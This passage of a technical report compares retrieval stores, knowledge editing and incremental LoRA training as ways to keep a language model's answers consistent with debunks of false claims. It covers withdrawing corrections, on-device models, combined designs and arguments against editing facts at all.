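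Updating the retrieval store would be in time for only three percentage points more of the narrative's views than editing the model would. Speed is therefore a weak reason to reject editing, and the side effects of editing matter more. Training on a single debunk would also be in time for 43% of the views, but training on every debunk this way makes models lose earlier facts.

### Withdrawing an update

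With a curated store, a maintainer can withdraw a debunk by deleting its record, but replacing the record is usually better. If investigators found that a different Russian weapon had hit the cathedral, deleting the record would leave a recently trained model with no information and an older one with whatever it had learned. The maintainer could instead write a new record that identifies the weapon and explains that earlier reports blamed a Geran-2. The maintainer also has to remove any copies of the old record from system prompts and saved answers. On the open web, only the publisher can correct the page, and other sites may keep quoting the old version.

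Withdrawing a knowledge edit means reapplying all the others to the original weights. After a month of 30 edits a day, reapplying the remaining 899 one at a time, at 16 seconds each, would take about four hours, not counting testing. A method that calculates edits together would be faster. GRACE and similar methods don't require reapplication because they keep corrections outside the weights, so the maintainer can delete a single entry.

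After incremental training, how easily a developer can withdraw a correction depends on how the update was stored. If the correction is still in a separate LoRA file, the developer can remove that file, but this also removes every other debunk in it. Storing each debunk in its own file would avoid this, but the model would then have to use hundreds of corrections at once, and none of these studies tested whether they would interfere with each other.

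Merging a batch of debunks into the weights leaves no separate file to remove if one of them turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer merges a batch every month and learns in June that a debunk from March was wrong. The developer has to load the version saved at the end of February and repeat the training for March through June without that debunk. Each saved version of a model with 8 billion weights takes up only about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so most of the effort goes into repeating the training and testing. Training the model to give the opposite answer would be quicker, but traces of the old answer could remain.

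### Offline and on-device models

A model on a phone or in a field hospital may have no internet connection. It can still use retrieval without live web search, because the device can hold its own store of records. A record with about 1 kilobyte of text and a vector of 768 numbers takes up roughly 4 kilobytes, so a year's 11,000 debunks would need about 45 megabytes. A small language model with 3 billion weights takes up at least 1.5 gigabytes, even when compressed. Retrieval would also need an embedding model on the device, which would probably be larger than the store. The device has to connect occasionally to receive new records, just as it would to receive new weights.

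Retrieval also uses time and battery power. In the WikiBigEdit test, it roughly doubled the time to process a question, and retrieving 100 entries instead of one tripled it. Those questions were very short, so even two entries made the prompt much longer. The same entries would add proportionally less to a long conversation.

Some developers can't rely on a store. A company that releases a model's weights can't control whether people who download it also install a search tool, and a voice assistant may have to answer faster than a search allows. Thede and colleagues compared methods that don't slow down answers. LoRA with merging did best over the full set of updates, but it overtook plain LoRA only after about 100,000. Plain LoRA might therefore do as well for a few thousand debunks, and a developer could still remove it. The evidence doesn't cover models small enough for most phones.

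### Retrieval first, training later

Retrieval is fast and training can improve reasoning about new facts, so a developer might use both. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes an early design that fine-tunes a model on specialised material and then adds retrieval, because the trained knowledge doesn't change after the last update.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether combining training with retrieval helps. In the study by Ovadia and colleagues, adding training to retrieval lowered Mistral 7B's score from 87.5% to 83.0%, but SYNAPSE with ten retrieved facts did better than the same ten facts alone on every type of question. The older study only trained models to continue Wikipedia text, whereas SYNAPSE also rewarded good answers. The questions in the older study could usually be answered from one passage, which left training little to add. SYNAPSE's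 biggest gains over retrieval were on questions about consequences, where adding retrieved facts lowered its score from 84.3% to 76.9%.

In a combined design, the maintainer could add each debunk to the store on the day it appears. Once a month, the developer would train a new LoRA correction for the original model on all the debunks that still stand, worded to avoid negation neglect. Waiting a month would give fact-checkers time to revise a verdict before it enters the weights.

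The developer should test the trained model with the store switched off. Otherwise the model could copy the right answer from a record even if training had failed or had taught it the false claim. A second test, with the store on, should check that the model still follows new records, because O'Neill and colleagues found that repeated training made a model worse at using facts in its context.

Keeping the records after the model has been trained on them preserves the sources and dates that users need, as well as the quickest way to correct the model later, although a smaller store would be easier to search. If the verdict later changes, deleting the record no longer withdraws the debunk, because the weights contain it too. The maintainer has to replace the record with one that states the new verdict and rely on the model to follow it until the next training run. No study has tested this whole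 cycle on debunks.

### The case against editing facts at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that nobody should rely on editing to keep a model factually correct, however good the methods become. They reject the premise that a language model, which learns to produce likely text, can serve as a dependable store of facts. Facts also change too quickly and in too many places for anyone to correct them one by one. Editors would tend to fix well-known facts and neglect obscure ones, which would leave the model inconsistent. Constant corrections could also encourage people to trust a model's unsupported answers.

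Pinter and Elhadad prefer retrieval, which separates facts from the ability to use language, and methods that tie each statement to a source. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work. He et al. reach a similar conclusion from their experiments and advise against changing a model's weights for minor updates.

Researchers who work on editing concede part of this. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* calls the field's conceptual foundations "shaky" and compares editing to belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how someone should change their beliefs when they learn something new. It still maintains that the problem needs solving, because people need to control the knowledge inside language models. Some editing researchers also aim to do more than correct single facts. *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* cites work that proposes editing to make a model's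 answers consistent when it gets a fact right but its implications wrong.

The argument about numbers is weaker for debunks than for facts in general, because a maintainer only has to correct the false claims that people are likely to ask about. But even 30 corrections a day would soon exceed what most editing methods have handled reliably. The objection about trust applies equally to incremental training, which also produces answers without a source the reader can check.

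The reply is most persuasive for falsehoods a model learned in training. Retrieval leaves those in the weights, so the model can still repeat them whenever the search fails or someone runs it without retrieval. For a claim invented after the cutoff, such as the one about the monastery, an edit would only add an answer that a record could supply with its source attached.
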